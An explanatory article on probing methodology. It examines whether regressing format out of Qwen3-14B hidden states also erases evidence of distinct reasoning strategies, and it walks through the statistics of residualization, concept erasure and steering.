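# When removing format confounds from model internals also removes the behavior being studied

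## What is a reasoning probe, and why remove format?

A reasoning probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to predict what kind of reasoning a question calls for. Logicians traditionally distinguish three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to reach a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalizes from observed cases to a probable rule, and abduction picks the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. Researchers want to know whether a model handles the three differently or uses much the same procedure for all of them. They can't reliably tell from the final answer, because a model can reach the same correct answer in several ways.

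A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activity, and it can succeed without detecting reasoning. Questions that call for different kinds of reasoning usually also differ in format, such as the number of answer options, the length of the passage, or the layout, so a classifier can tell them apart by format alone. Some researchers therefore subtract format from the model's internal activity before they train the classifier. Whether this cleans up the evidence or destroys it depends on whether format also affects how the model reasons.

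### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the computation as a running sum. Leaving out some scaling steps, the hidden state *h* at layer *ℓ* is

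*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ* − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

Attention carries information from one token position to another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because every layer adds to the sum, information from the input, such as the number of answer options, can remain in the upper layers even if no later step depends on it.

A linear probe predicts a label from one of these vectors. It computes a score for each label by multiplying each number in the vector by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant, then picks the label with the highest score. The score for label *k* is *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ, where *h* is the vector, *w*ₖ holds the weights for that label and *b*ₖ is the constant. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples without changing the model, then measure accuracy on held-out examples. They often keep the probe this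 simple because a more flexible classifier might compute the property itself from partial information in the vector, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

Researchers have never fully agreed on what a high probe score means. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) found that they had taken it to show that a representation is of good quality, that information in it is readable or extractable, and sometimes how the model performs its original task, often without defining these terms. In work on reasoning, researchers usually infer that the model has a separate internal representation for each kind of reasoning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) challenged that inference in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, with experiments on Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state.

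### Source, intended type and strategy

To train a reasoning probe, a researcher needs hundreds of questions labelled by type of reasoning. Researchers can't see which type a model is using just by watching it run, so they usually label each question according to the benchmark it came from. Sahoo and colleagues labelled every question from LogiQA 2.0, a test of formal logic, as deductive. They labelled questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, as inductive, and questions from αNLI, where the task is to choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations, as abductive.

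Such a label records a question's source, meaning the dataset it came from. Researchers use it as a stand-in for the intended reasoning type, the kind of reasoning the benchmark's designers wanted to test. But they hope to draw conclusions about the model's strategy, meaning how it actually works on the question.

A benchmark meant to test one type of reasoning may require several. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, concede that ARC questions may call for more than one type. A model also may not reason the way the benchmark's designers intended. Given a deduction question with four options, it might derive the conclusion from the premises and then look for it in the list, or it might test each option and eliminate those that contradict the passage. Both strategies lead to the same answer. Elimination also works on abduction questions, so a model may use the same strategy for two intended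 types of reasoning, or different strategies for one type.

An invented example shows how a probe can reach perfect accuracy without detecting reasoning. Suppose a dataset has 100 deduction questions with four options each and 100 abduction questions with two each, and one number in the hidden state, *x*, tracks how many options the prompt lists. A probe that computes *x* − 3 and predicts "deduction" when the result is positive will label all 200 questions correctly, even if the rest of the vector contains no information about reasoning. If two wrong options are deleted from a deduction question, its logic is unchanged, but *x* falls to 2, the score falls to −1, and the probe predicts "abduction". A test set from the same two benchmarks contains no such question, so the measured accuracy stays at 100 percent.

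Now suppose the hidden state holds a trace of deduction as well as the option count. Let *t* be 1 for deduction and 0 for abduction, and let *n* be 1 for four options and 0 for two. In these data *t* equals *n* on every question, so a probe with the score *λt* + (1 − *λ*)*n* gives the same results whether it relies on the reasoning (*λ* = 1), the option count (*λ* = 0) or any blend of the two. More questions from the same benchmarks would not distinguish these cases, because they repeat the same pairing.

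Looser correlations cause problems too. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves in two lines that a probe can classify perfectly and still respond to a nuisance. Let *T* be the property of interest and *N* the nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and let the probe's score be *T* + *αN*, with *α* between 0 and 1. Every example with the property scores at least 1 and every example without it scores at most *α*, so the probe ranks them perfectly, but its score still changes with *N*. Klein then looked for this effect in linear classifiers trained to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using training data in which gender matched the stereotype 90 percent of the time. On one model, 65 classifiers were statistically equivalent to the best in accuracy. Swapping only the gender in a biography moved their occupation scores by 9 to 42 percent of the distance between the two professions,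 depending on the classifier. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when gender and occupation were no longer correlated in the training data.

The problem in that last result came from the training data, and probes can do better than surface cues. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a user's query required, and the test included 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes reached 79 percent accuracy on the property under test, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers that used only the text. A high accuracy score alone therefore does not show whether a probe is relying on format.

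### Present, used, or a distinct strategy

A paper with an accurate probe can claim that some information is present in the hidden states, that the model uses it, or that the model follows a distinct strategy for each type of reasoning. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs additional evidence.

Earlier studies give reasons to be careful when interpreting a probe's accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label. A linear probe still reached 71.2 percent accuracy on these labels, compared with 97.2 percent on real parts of speech, so some of a probe's accuracy may come from memorizing. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property, with accuracy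 of up to about 80 percent.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) with a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the hidden state into thousands of component features and made two rankings, one by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both. Removing shared features flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Much of what this probe relied on had little effect on the answer. How much the directions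 a probe finds affect the output also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3 14B often recovered the relation between a concept and its parent category reasonably well, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

Even proof that a model uses the information a probe finds would not show that it has a distinct strategy for each type of reasoning. The model might use the information "this is an abduction question" only to limit its reply to A or B, then work out which is right as it would on any other question. Evidence for distinct strategies has to show that the steps between question and answer differ across types of reasoning.

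The third claim can be true even if the difference depends on format, though. A model that eliminates wrong answers when given a list of options, and derives the answer when given none, has two strategies, and the format determines which one it uses.

### Subtracting format, and what may go with it

The usual remedy for a suspect probe is residualization. Researchers describe each prompt by a few format variables, such as its length and number of options, and fit a regression that predicts every number in the hidden state from those variables. They then subtract the predictions and train a new probe on the residuals. In the example with 200 questions, the option count predicts *x* exactly, so the residual of *x* is zero for every question and a probe can no longer use *x* − 3 to separate them. If the new probe still succeeds, something other than the subtracted format separates the questions.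 If it drops to chance, researchers usually conclude that the original probe had picked up only format.

Removing format is meant to correct for a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither affects the other. Age is a common example in medicine. Older people are more likely to take tablets for high blood pressure and also more likely to have a stroke, so people on the tablets may have more strokes in raw hospital records even if the tablets prevent them. Comparing people of the same age removes that distortion. Researchers who residualize treat format much as this comparison treats age. A benchmark's designers chose both what it tests and how it looks, so type and format are correlated, possibly for reasons unrelated to how a model reasons.

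But if the analyst of the hospital records goes further and compares only patients with the same blood pressure, the tablets can look useless even though they work. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, pooled 48 randomized trials with 344,716 participants and found that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 5 mm Hg cut the risk of stroke by 13 percent. Suppose for simplicity that the risk of stroke depends only on pressure and is 5 percent at a reading of 150 and 4 percent at 140. A tablet that brings a patient from 150 down to 140 then lowers the risk by one percentage point. But the analyst compares this patient with an untreated one whose pressure is also 140. Both have a 4 percent risk, so the analyst finds no benefit.

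Blood pressure here is a mediator, a step on the causal path from the tablet to the stroke. Holding it fixed blocks the path along which the drug works. Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the whole effect runs through a single mediator, adjusting for that mediator makes the estimate exactly zero. This correctly shows that the tablet doesn't prevent strokes by any route other than blood pressure, but it misleads an analyst who wants to know whether to prescribe it. Analysts need to know what causes what to tell this mistake from a proper adjustment for age, because the regression arithmetic is the same in both cases.

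Format may be only a confound, or it may affect which strategy the model uses. Suppose a list of four options leads a model to eliminate wrong answers, while an open question leads it to derive the answer step by step. Elimination then occurs exactly when there are options, so a regression on format predicts the trace that elimination leaves in the hidden state, along with everything else that depends on the options. Subtracting the prediction removes both, and a probe trained on what remains falls to chance. The probe would also fall to chance on a model that encoded the number of options but reasoned the same way in both formats. The result after residualization therefore can't show whether a model reasons differently across formats, which is what the study set out to find.

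## What did removing format from Qwen3-14B show?

Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe that perfectly distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions using the hidden states of Qwen3-14B. After they used regression to remove format from those states, a new probe did no better than guessing. They concluded that the original probe had detected only format, and that the model uses much the same strategy on all three types of question. They are mostly right about the probe, if "format" covers every difference between the benchmarks. Their conclusion about strategy doesn't follow, because the regression would have erased distinct strategies too, and their two other tests were too weak to show whether the strategies differ.

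### The experiment

Sahoo and colleagues put 250 questions from each of their three benchmarks into the same template. It contained the context, the question, the lettered options and an instruction to think step by step before giving a letter. Qwen3-14B answered 86 percent of the 750 questions correctly.

| Benchmark | Intended reasoning type | Options | Correct out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | 4 | 183 (73.2%) |
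| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | 4 | 234 (93.6%) |
| αNLI | Abductive | 2 | 228 (91.2%) |

For each question, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its response. They trained a separate probe on each layer and measured its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the questions, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating so that every question was tested once. The probes were near chance in the early layers, as expected, because the template always ends with the same words and attention needs some layers to carry information about the question to that position. Accuracy had reached 100 percent by layer 32 of 40.

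The hidden states at layer 32 also formed three separate clusters, with less than 1.5 percent overlap by the measure Sahoo and colleagues used. The clusters differed in shape too, with points varying in an estimated 20.6 independent directions for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. The paper argues that all of this is an artifact of format.

Qwen3-14B also has a thinking mode, in which it writes a block of reasoning before its visible response. Sahoo and colleagues turned this mode off because, they argued, the structure of these blocks varies with the type of reasoning and would add another format confound. This argument is in some tension with their conclusion. If the model's reasoning takes one form on deductive questions and another on abductive ones, that may well be a difference in strategy, which is what they were looking for.

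### Four checks for format

Sahoo and colleagues then tested whether format could explain the perfect score. They trained a second probe to predict which benchmark a question came from, and it also reached 100 percent. They reported 33.3 percent accuracy for a classifier that saw only the number of answer options. When they set aside αNLI, the only benchmark with two options, a probe could still tell LogiQA questions from ARC questions almost perfectly across the 500 four-option questions.

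The main check was residualization, which subtracted from the layer-32 hidden states whatever ridge regression, a method that penalizes large coefficients, could predict from a question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. A probe trained on the residuals identified the intended reasoning type about 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, a difference of about one correct answer in 750 questions. A probe for source did equally badly.

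Sahoo and colleagues call the original separation "entirely format-driven" and say the same problem affects any study that draws each type of reasoning from its own dataset. They recommend that researchers always report how well a probe predicts the source dataset, include residual analysis as a standard control, and compare steering (pushing hidden states in a chosen direction) with pushes in random directions. They also call for benchmarks in which deductive, inductive and abductive questions share the same layout, number of options and vocabulary.

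The advice to report source accuracy is sound and takes almost no work to follow. In this dataset, a probe for source and a probe for reasoning type are the same classifier. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing.

Sahoo and colleagues also have a good argument that their probe detected each question's source. ARC questions may mix types of reasoning, so a probe that responded only to the reasoning would probably disagree with the benchmark label on some of them. Theirs never did, so the hidden states must contain information about source. They might also contain information about strategy, but a perfect score on source can't show whether they do.

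### Source and reasoning type were one variable

Each of the three benchmarks matches exactly one reasoning label. LogiQA, for example, supplies all of the "deductive" questions and no others. A regression that subtracts whatever the benchmark predicts therefore also subtracts whatever the label predicts, which leaves a linear probe for that label almost nothing to detect. The subtraction itself caused the fall to chance, so Sahoo and colleagues would have seen about the same 33.5 percent with any model, whether it had one strategy or three.

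The number of options adds nothing to this regression, because source already determines it. Response length does vary within a benchmark, but the model writes its response after it has computed the hidden state, so length can't be a cause of that state and may be a result of the strategy. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) examined a probe for how long a model would reason, and found that it predicted longer reasoning for questions that called for enumeration or a particular form of answer, and shorter reasoning for questions that called for direct computation. Subtracting response length may therefore also remove some of the information about strategy.

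Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty in their limitations, noting that a regression on source can explain nearly all the variance and may remove genuine signal along with format. They leave for future work a run that subtracts only the number of options and the response length.

The paper's own comparison of LogiQA with ARC suggests how that run might turn out. All 500 of those questions have four options, so subtracting the effect of option count shifts all their hidden states by the same amount and leaves the gap between the two benchmarks unchanged. Unless response length accounts for the gap, a probe would still separate deductive from inductive questions well above chance, and the paper's central number would be very different. That result wouldn't demonstrate distinct strategies either, since LogiQA questions come with a passage and ARC questions are about science.

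Leaving source out reduces but does not eliminate the risk of erasing a real signal. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) regressed seven surface features of a written solution, such as its word count and digit count, out of a model's internal activity. The paper warns that this may also have removed useful semantic information correlated with those features.

Sahoo and colleagues also have to use the word "format" very broadly to explain the LogiQA and ARC comparison. Option count can't separate these two benchmarks, so they attribute the remaining difference to vocabulary, syntax and domain. But a logic puzzle and a science question differ in what the solver has to do as well as in how they look. Source captures all of these differences, including whatever makes a question deductive.

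### The option-count figure

The 33.3 percent that Sahoo and colleagues report for option count alone looks like a mistake. A classifier that sees only the number of options can label every two-option question abductive, which is right 250 times. It can label every four-option question deductive, which is right for 250 of the 500. Its accuracy is then

(250 + 250) / 750 = 66.7 percent.

Labeling every four-option question inductive gives the same result. If the classifier were given only the 645 questions that the model answered correctly, the best rule would score (228 + 234) / 645, or 71.6 percent.

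A classifier that gives every question the same label, regardless of the number of options, scores 33.3 percent on these data. The figure may also be a partial count, since the 250 αNLI questions are exactly a third of the total and the paper describes 33.3 percent as "exactly the prior for the αNLI class".

Either way, the error weakens the paper's case that option count is easy to exploit, which 66.7 percent would have supported much better. The residual result doesn't depend on the number, because source carries the same information. Still, the paper links to a code repository, and the error is a good reason for someone to rerun the analysis.

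### Do the written responses show a single strategy?

Since the residual probe can't distinguish one strategy from three, the claim that the model uses a single strategy rests mostly on the text it wrote. Sahoo and colleagues wrote a short description of each type of reasoning. They used the model's last layer to turn the descriptions and the model's responses into vectors, then matched each response to the description whose vector was closest in direction, as measured by cosine similarity. The assigned type matched the intended type 42.5 percent of the time. They call this only marginally above the 33.3 percent expected by chance, and infer a "largely uniform" strategy.

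Earlier in the paper they had set a different standard. Agreement significantly above 33.3 percent, they wrote, would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. With 750 responses, chance would produce 250 matches on average, with a standard deviation of

√(750 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 12.9.

An agreement of 42.5 percent is about 319 matches, which is 69 more than expected by chance, or 5.3 standard deviations. If the 42.5 percent covers only the 645 correct responses, the excess is still 4.9 standard deviations. Chance would produce a result like this less than once in a million tries, so by the paper's standard the test found adaptation.

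However, the effect is small. A method that recognized the intended type in 14 percent of responses and guessed on the rest would also agree with the intended type about 42.5 percent of the time. Either the model barely changes how it reasons, or the method is bad at detecting the change.

There are two good reasons to doubt the method. First, its description of abductive reasoning includes eliminating weaker hypotheses and ruling out alternatives, which is also what a test-taker does with a list of options. A model that works through a LogiQA question by elimination may therefore match the abductive description and count as a disagreement. Second, agreement measures whether the model reasons as the benchmark's designers intended, not whether it reasons differently on different benchmarks. A model that eliminated options on LogiQA, applied rules on ARC and generalized from examples on αNLI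 would have three strategies and an agreement of zero.

Cosine similarity can also mislabel responses, because one description may be closer to every response than the others are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responses have a baseline similarity of 0.80 to the deductive description and 0.70 to each of the other two, and that writing a response in the style of one description raises its similarity to that description by 0.05. An abductive response then scores 0.80 for deduction and 0.75 for abduction. The method labels it and every other response deductive, so agreement is exactly one third even though the style changed each time. A table of intended types against assigned types would reveal this bias.

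The method can also err in the other direction, because a response may resemble the abductive description just by containing words like "evidence" and "explanation", whatever steps the model took. So the 42.5 percent is poor evidence for either adaptation or uniformity. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the descriptions may miss subtle differences, and they suggest counting explicit syllogisms, eliminated hypotheses and listed patterns instead, which would come much closer to measuring strategy.

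### Steering on 15 questions

Sahoo and colleagues also intervened on the model directly. They computed the average hidden state for each type of reasoning, took the difference between two averages, and added a vector in that direction at layer 32 while the model was responding. If this direction controls how the model reasons, the vector should have more effect than one of the same strength in a random direction. Of the questions the model had previously got wrong, it answered 40.0 percent correctly with the targeted direction and an average of 31.7 percent with 20 random directions.

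These percentages come from at most 15 of the model's 105 errors. The reported figures are consistent with 6 corrected answers out of 15 for the targeted direction and 95 out of 300 for the random ones (15 questions times 20 directions). An average random direction therefore corrected 4.75 questions, and the targeted direction corrected 1.25 more.

To get a p-value, they counted the random directions that did at least as well as the targeted one. There were five, so

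*p* = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

With 20 random directions, the smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/21, or about 0.048. The result could pass the usual 5 percent threshold only if the targeted direction beat every random direction outright.

The test could easily miss a real effect. If a random direction corrects each question with a probability of 31.7 percent, independently of the others, and the targeted direction's true rate is 60 percent, the test would reach significance only about 56 percent of the time. If the true rate were 50 percent, it would do so about 29 percent of the time. The observed 6 successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent (a 95 percent Wilson interval). The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the direction corrects nearly every error, but it can't rule out an effect almost twice that of a random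 direction.

Corrected answers are also a loose measure of strategy. αNLI questions have only two options, so anything that switches a wrong answer to the other letter corrects it. A random push can do this by disrupting the model's processing, which may partly explain why random pushes did so well. The share of responses that changed reasoning type is closer to what the study was about, but the paper describes it only as "comparable" for targeted and random directions.

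Sahoo and colleagues steered at layer 32 because the probe was most accurate there. They report in an appendix that steering at earlier layers changed the responses more than steering at layer 32, but no more than random directions did. The model's approach may already be fixed by layer 32.

Adding two conflicting vectors at once made every response incoherent. Adding random pairs of vectors did the same, so the comparison could not show a difference between conflicting and random pairs.

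A null result from steering is more informative when researchers estimate how large an effect to expect, because readers can then compare the measured change with that estimate. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* makes this estimate for the length of a model's reasoning. If length followed the probe's reading one for one, strong steering in opposite directions would produce lengths that differ by 0.26 to 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 30 to 45 percent in tokens. Sahoo and colleagues give no comparable figure for Qwen3-14B.

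### Follow-up work

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication or a reply. Two later papers study similar questions in other models, and both handle format without subtracting the label itself.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared mathematics problems with factual questions on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family as the one Sahoo and colleagues used. The labels again came from the datasets. In a first version, prompt length alone classified about 96.5 percent of the questions correctly. Nabi then chose 400 questions so that the two groups had similar lengths, a method that leaves the hidden states unchanged. Length alone now scored 64.75 percent, while a probe on the hidden states still scored 99.75 percent. But a classifier based on word frequencies reached 96 percent without using the model, so Nabi limits the conclusion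 to these groups of tasks.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) tested five newer models in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* They cite the Qwen3-14B paper as published in the July 2026 proceedings of the Workshop on Trustworthy NLP. They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Eight, such as anatomy and prehistory, represented knowledge, and eight, such as formal logic and college physics, represented reasoning. Every question had four options and the same basic prompt, so neither the number of options nor the layout could reveal whether a question was labeled knowledge or reasoning.

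They also held out whole subjects, so a probe tested on formal logic, for instance, had no formal logic questions in its training data. The probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on macro-F1, a measure similar to accuracy that gives both classes equal weight. A classifier given only the prompt text scored 0.755. In a matched comparison, the hidden-state probes scored 0.017 to 0.070 higher than the text classifier, but the difference was not significant for any model.

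With ordinary cross-validation, a probe can score well by identifying which subject each question comes from. Holding out whole subjects guards against this. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad split the 16 subjects into meaningless alphabetical groups and trained a probe on one of the models to predict the group. The probe scored 0.802 when questions from every subject appeared in both training and test data, but only 0.574 when they held out whole subjects, because it had learned to identify the subjects and match each one to its group.

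Sahoo and colleagues couldn't run this check because they had only one benchmark for each type of reasoning. They reported that their 100 percent was significant (*p* < 0.0002) in a test that randomly shuffled the labels 5,000 times. But there are only six ways to assign three labels to three whole benchmarks. A probe that can recognize the benchmarks would learn all six perfectly, so *p* is 1 if whole benchmarks are shuffled.

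Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also tried subtraction as a secondary analysis, regressing features of the prompt's wording out of the hidden states. Macro-F1 fell by 10.7 to 19.1 points, and no model's result remained significant at the 1 percent level they had set in advance. The scores were still between 0.61 and 0.70, because the wording was related to the label but not identical to it. The adjusted states also still contained plenty of information about the questions, since a probe identified the right subject out of 16 with a macro-F1 of at least 0.765, compared with 0.0625 by chance.

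They then tested how large a difference their adjusted probe could detect by adding artificial signals of known size to one model's hidden states. The probe detected none of the ten signals at sizes up to two standard deviations, and only five of ten at four. They therefore warn against treating their null results as evidence that no moderate signal exists. The same test on Qwen3-14B would have exposed the flaw in the residual analysis. Because the regression included source as a predictor, it would have subtracted almost all of any artificial signal that marked the type of reasoning, regardless of the signal's size.

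## What does regressing out format do to a hidden state?

Regressing source out of a set of hidden states moves every dataset's average to the same point. After that, a linear probe can't predict source, or any label that matches source one for one. If format and strategy are correlated but not identical, the regression also removes part of the strategy signal. How much it removes depends on the strength of the correlation, whatever its cause.

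### Subtracting each dataset's mean

Suppose a study has three datasets and codes source as three indicator variables. Each indicator is 1 for questions from its own dataset and 0 for the rest. A least-squares regression then predicts each number in the hidden state separately. For a question from dataset *k*, only one indicator is 1, so the prediction is a constant *c*ₖ. Least squares picks the constant that minimizes

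Σ (*h*ᵢ − *c*ₖ)²

over the questions *i* in that dataset, and the minimum is at their mean. Across all the numbers in the vector, the residual is

*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − *m*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the mean hidden state of the dataset.

If one coordinate takes the values 7, 8 and 9 on three logic questions and 2, 3 and 4 on three science questions, regressing out the dataset indicators leaves residuals of −1, 0 and 1 for both sets. Each dataset's points are now centered at zero, but the spacing between them is unchanged. Adding more format variables, such as response length, doesn't separate the centers again. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every predictor, so they average zero within each dataset as long as the regression includes the dataset indicators.

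Subtracting a mean doesn't change the distances between points in the same cluster, so the regression can't explain differences in dimensionality, which depends on those distances. Sahoo and colleagues attribute all the differences between their three clusters to format, including the differences in dimensionality. Format may be the cause of those too, but the fall in probe accuracy is no evidence that it is.

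### Why a linear probe then fails

A linear probe gives a hidden state *h* the score *w* · *h* + *b*. Its average score over a class is *w* · *m* + *b*, where *m* is the class mean, so classes with equal means get equal average scores whatever the weights are. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess if and only if all the class means are equal. The theorem covers every loss function that is convex in the score, including cross-entropy, which most probes minimize in training. The class means are equal exactly when every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the label.

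If the class means are equal, the probe's average score is the same for every class. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality). The probe therefore can't have a lower loss than a constant guess of that score.

Each source in the Qwen3-14B study had its own reasoning label, so making the means of the three sources equal also makes the means of the three labels equal. The best constant guess gives each label a probability of one third, so accuracy has to fall to about 33.3 percent. The average trace of any distinct strategy would have been part of *m*ₖ, so the regression would have subtracted it.

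Ridge regression leaves a little behind, because its penalty shrinks the coefficients. With *n* questions in each dataset, a penalty of *λ* and the indicators as the only predictors, it subtracts a fraction *n*/(*n* + *λ*) of each dataset's distance from the overall mean. The fraction left is *λ*/(*n* + *λ*). With 250 questions per dataset and a penalty of 1, the default in the scikit-learn library, that is

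1 / 251 ≈ 0.4 percent.

This is too little to help a probe much. Two class means that started 10 standard deviations apart would end up 0.04 apart, and the best cut-off between two normally distributed classes would be right 50.8 percent of the time.

The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose a coordinate equals 1 for 90 percent of class A and −9 for the other 10 percent, while class B has the same values with the signs reversed. Both means are zero, yet the rule "positive means A" is right 90 percent of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero. An ordinary linear probe therefore falls to chance, but that doesn't prove the classes have become indistinguishable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random member of one class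 above a random member of the other.

Residualization is a special case of concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues studied. They show that when the label of every example is known, the smallest edit that removes all covariance with the label, measured by the average squared change in the hidden state, is the least-squares residual plus a constant that restores the overall mean. Even the smallest edit can remove a strategy if no edit can remove the covariance with format and keep the strategy.

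### When format and strategy are only partly correlated

In many datasets, each strategy occurs with each format at least occasionally. Regressing out format then leaves some information about strategy in the hidden state, though often much less than one might expect.

Take an invented set of 2,000 prompts. Let *F* be +1 when the prompt lists answer options and −1 when it asks an open question. Let *S* be +1 when the model eliminates options or candidate answers and −1 when it derives the answer step by step. In 1,900 prompts the two agree, half of them at +1 and half at −1. In the other 100, also split evenly, they disagree. The correlation between them is

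(1,900 − 100) / 2,000 = 0.9.

The hidden state in this example has two coordinates. The strategy coordinate is *S* plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the format coordinate is *F* plus separate noise of the same size. A probe that guesses the strategy from the sign of the strategy coordinate is right 84.1 percent of the time. A probe that uses the sign of the format coordinate instead is right 80.7 percent of the time, because format predicts strategy so well. Residualization is supposed to catch probes like the second one, which reads only the format coordinate.

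Regressing the format coordinate on *F* gives a slope of 1. The residual is pure noise, and accuracy on it drops to 50 percent, as it should. Regressing the strategy coordinate on *F* gives a slope of 0.9, because *S* and *F* have a covariance of 0.9 and *F* has a variance of 1. The residual is

*S* − 0.9*F* + noise.

On the 1,900 prompts where *S* equals *F*, the signal shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the probe is right only 54.0 percent of the time. On the 100 exceptions the two terms add up, the signal grows to 1.9, and the probe is right 97.1 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is

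0.95 × 0.5398 + 0.05 × 0.9713 ≈ 56.1 percent.

Regressing out format removed most of the strategy signal because format happened to predict strategy, even though format never entered the strategy coordinate. A researcher who saw accuracy fall from 84.1 to 56.1 percent would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the original probe had mostly detected format.

The general formula takes a few lines. Let a coordinate be *aS* + *bF* + noise, where *S* and *F* each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is *ρ*, and the noise is unrelated to both. Its covariance with *S* is *a* + *bρ*. Regressing it on *F* gives a slope of *aρ* + *b*, so the residual is

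*a*(*S* − *ρF*) + noise.

The format term *bF* has gone completely. The covariance of the residual with *S* is

*a*(1 − *ρ*²),

because *S* has a covariance of 1 with itself and *ρ* with *F*. For a coordinate that holds only strategy, a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of the covariance survives.

| Correlation of format and strategy | Covariance that survives | Probe accuracy on the strategy coordinate |
|---|---|---|
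| 0 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75.2% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 66.9% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 56.1% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 50.0% |

The size of the drop doesn't show whether regression removed strategy or format. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, covariance with strategy falls by 0.81 both for a coordinate that holds only strategy (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and for one that holds only format at slightly lower strength (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.9). The two cases can be distinguished by the covariance that remains, which is 0.19 for the first coordinate and zero for the second. If the correlation is 1, the remainder is zero for both, and the data can't distinguish them.

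More sophisticated erasure methods have the same problem. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues designed for cases where a new example's label is unknown, would leave a probe with 54.9 percent accuracy in the same example, slightly less than plain residualization. It can't subtract each prompt's own *F*, so it discards a whole direction of the hidden state. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to remove a concept so that no classifier, linear or not, can recover it. Their guarantees assume that the concept is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. If it isn't, they note, perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't both be achieved, because some of the content worth keeping would reveal the concept. In a simulation, they found that small departures from independence did only a little damage, but a correlation of 0.9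 is a large departure.

### Adjusting for format means residualizing both sides

Researchers often describe residualization as "controlling for" format, as if it were the same as adding format to a regression as an extra predictor. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result in econometrics, shows how the two differ. Suppose a regression predicts an outcome from a variable of interest and some control variables. According to the theorem, the coefficient on the variable of interest can also be found in three steps:

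1. Regress the outcome on the controls and keep the residuals.
2. Regress the variable of interest on the controls and keep those residuals too.
3. Regress the outcome's residuals on the residuals of the variable of interest.

In the invented example, let the strategy coordinate be the outcome, *S* the variable of interest and *F* the control. The residual of the coordinate is *S* − 0.9*F* + noise, and the residual of *S* is *S* − 0.9*F*. Their covariance is 0.19, and the variance of the residual of *S* is also 0.19. The coefficient is therefore

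0.19 / 0.19 = 1,

which is exactly how strongly the coordinate encodes strategy. Residualizing only the hidden state and comparing it with the original *S*, whose variance is 1, gives 0.19 / 1 = 0.19. The full adjustment recovers the whole strategy signal, while the one-sided version understates it by a factor of five.

A probe runs the regression in the other direction, predicting the strategy from the hidden state. Its coefficient is the same whether or not *S* is residualized, because the residualized hidden state has no covariance with *F* and therefore has the same covariance with *S* as with *S* − 0.9*F*. But probing studies usually report how well a probe predicts, and that does change. The residualized strategy coordinate accounts for 3.0 percent of the total variance in *S*, compared with 16.0 percent of the variance that format leaves unexplained. The corresponding correlations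 are called semipartial and partial. The semipartial correlation is low here partly because it measures how well the hidden state predicts all the variation in strategy, including the 81 percent that format predicts, after everything format predicts has been removed from the hidden state.

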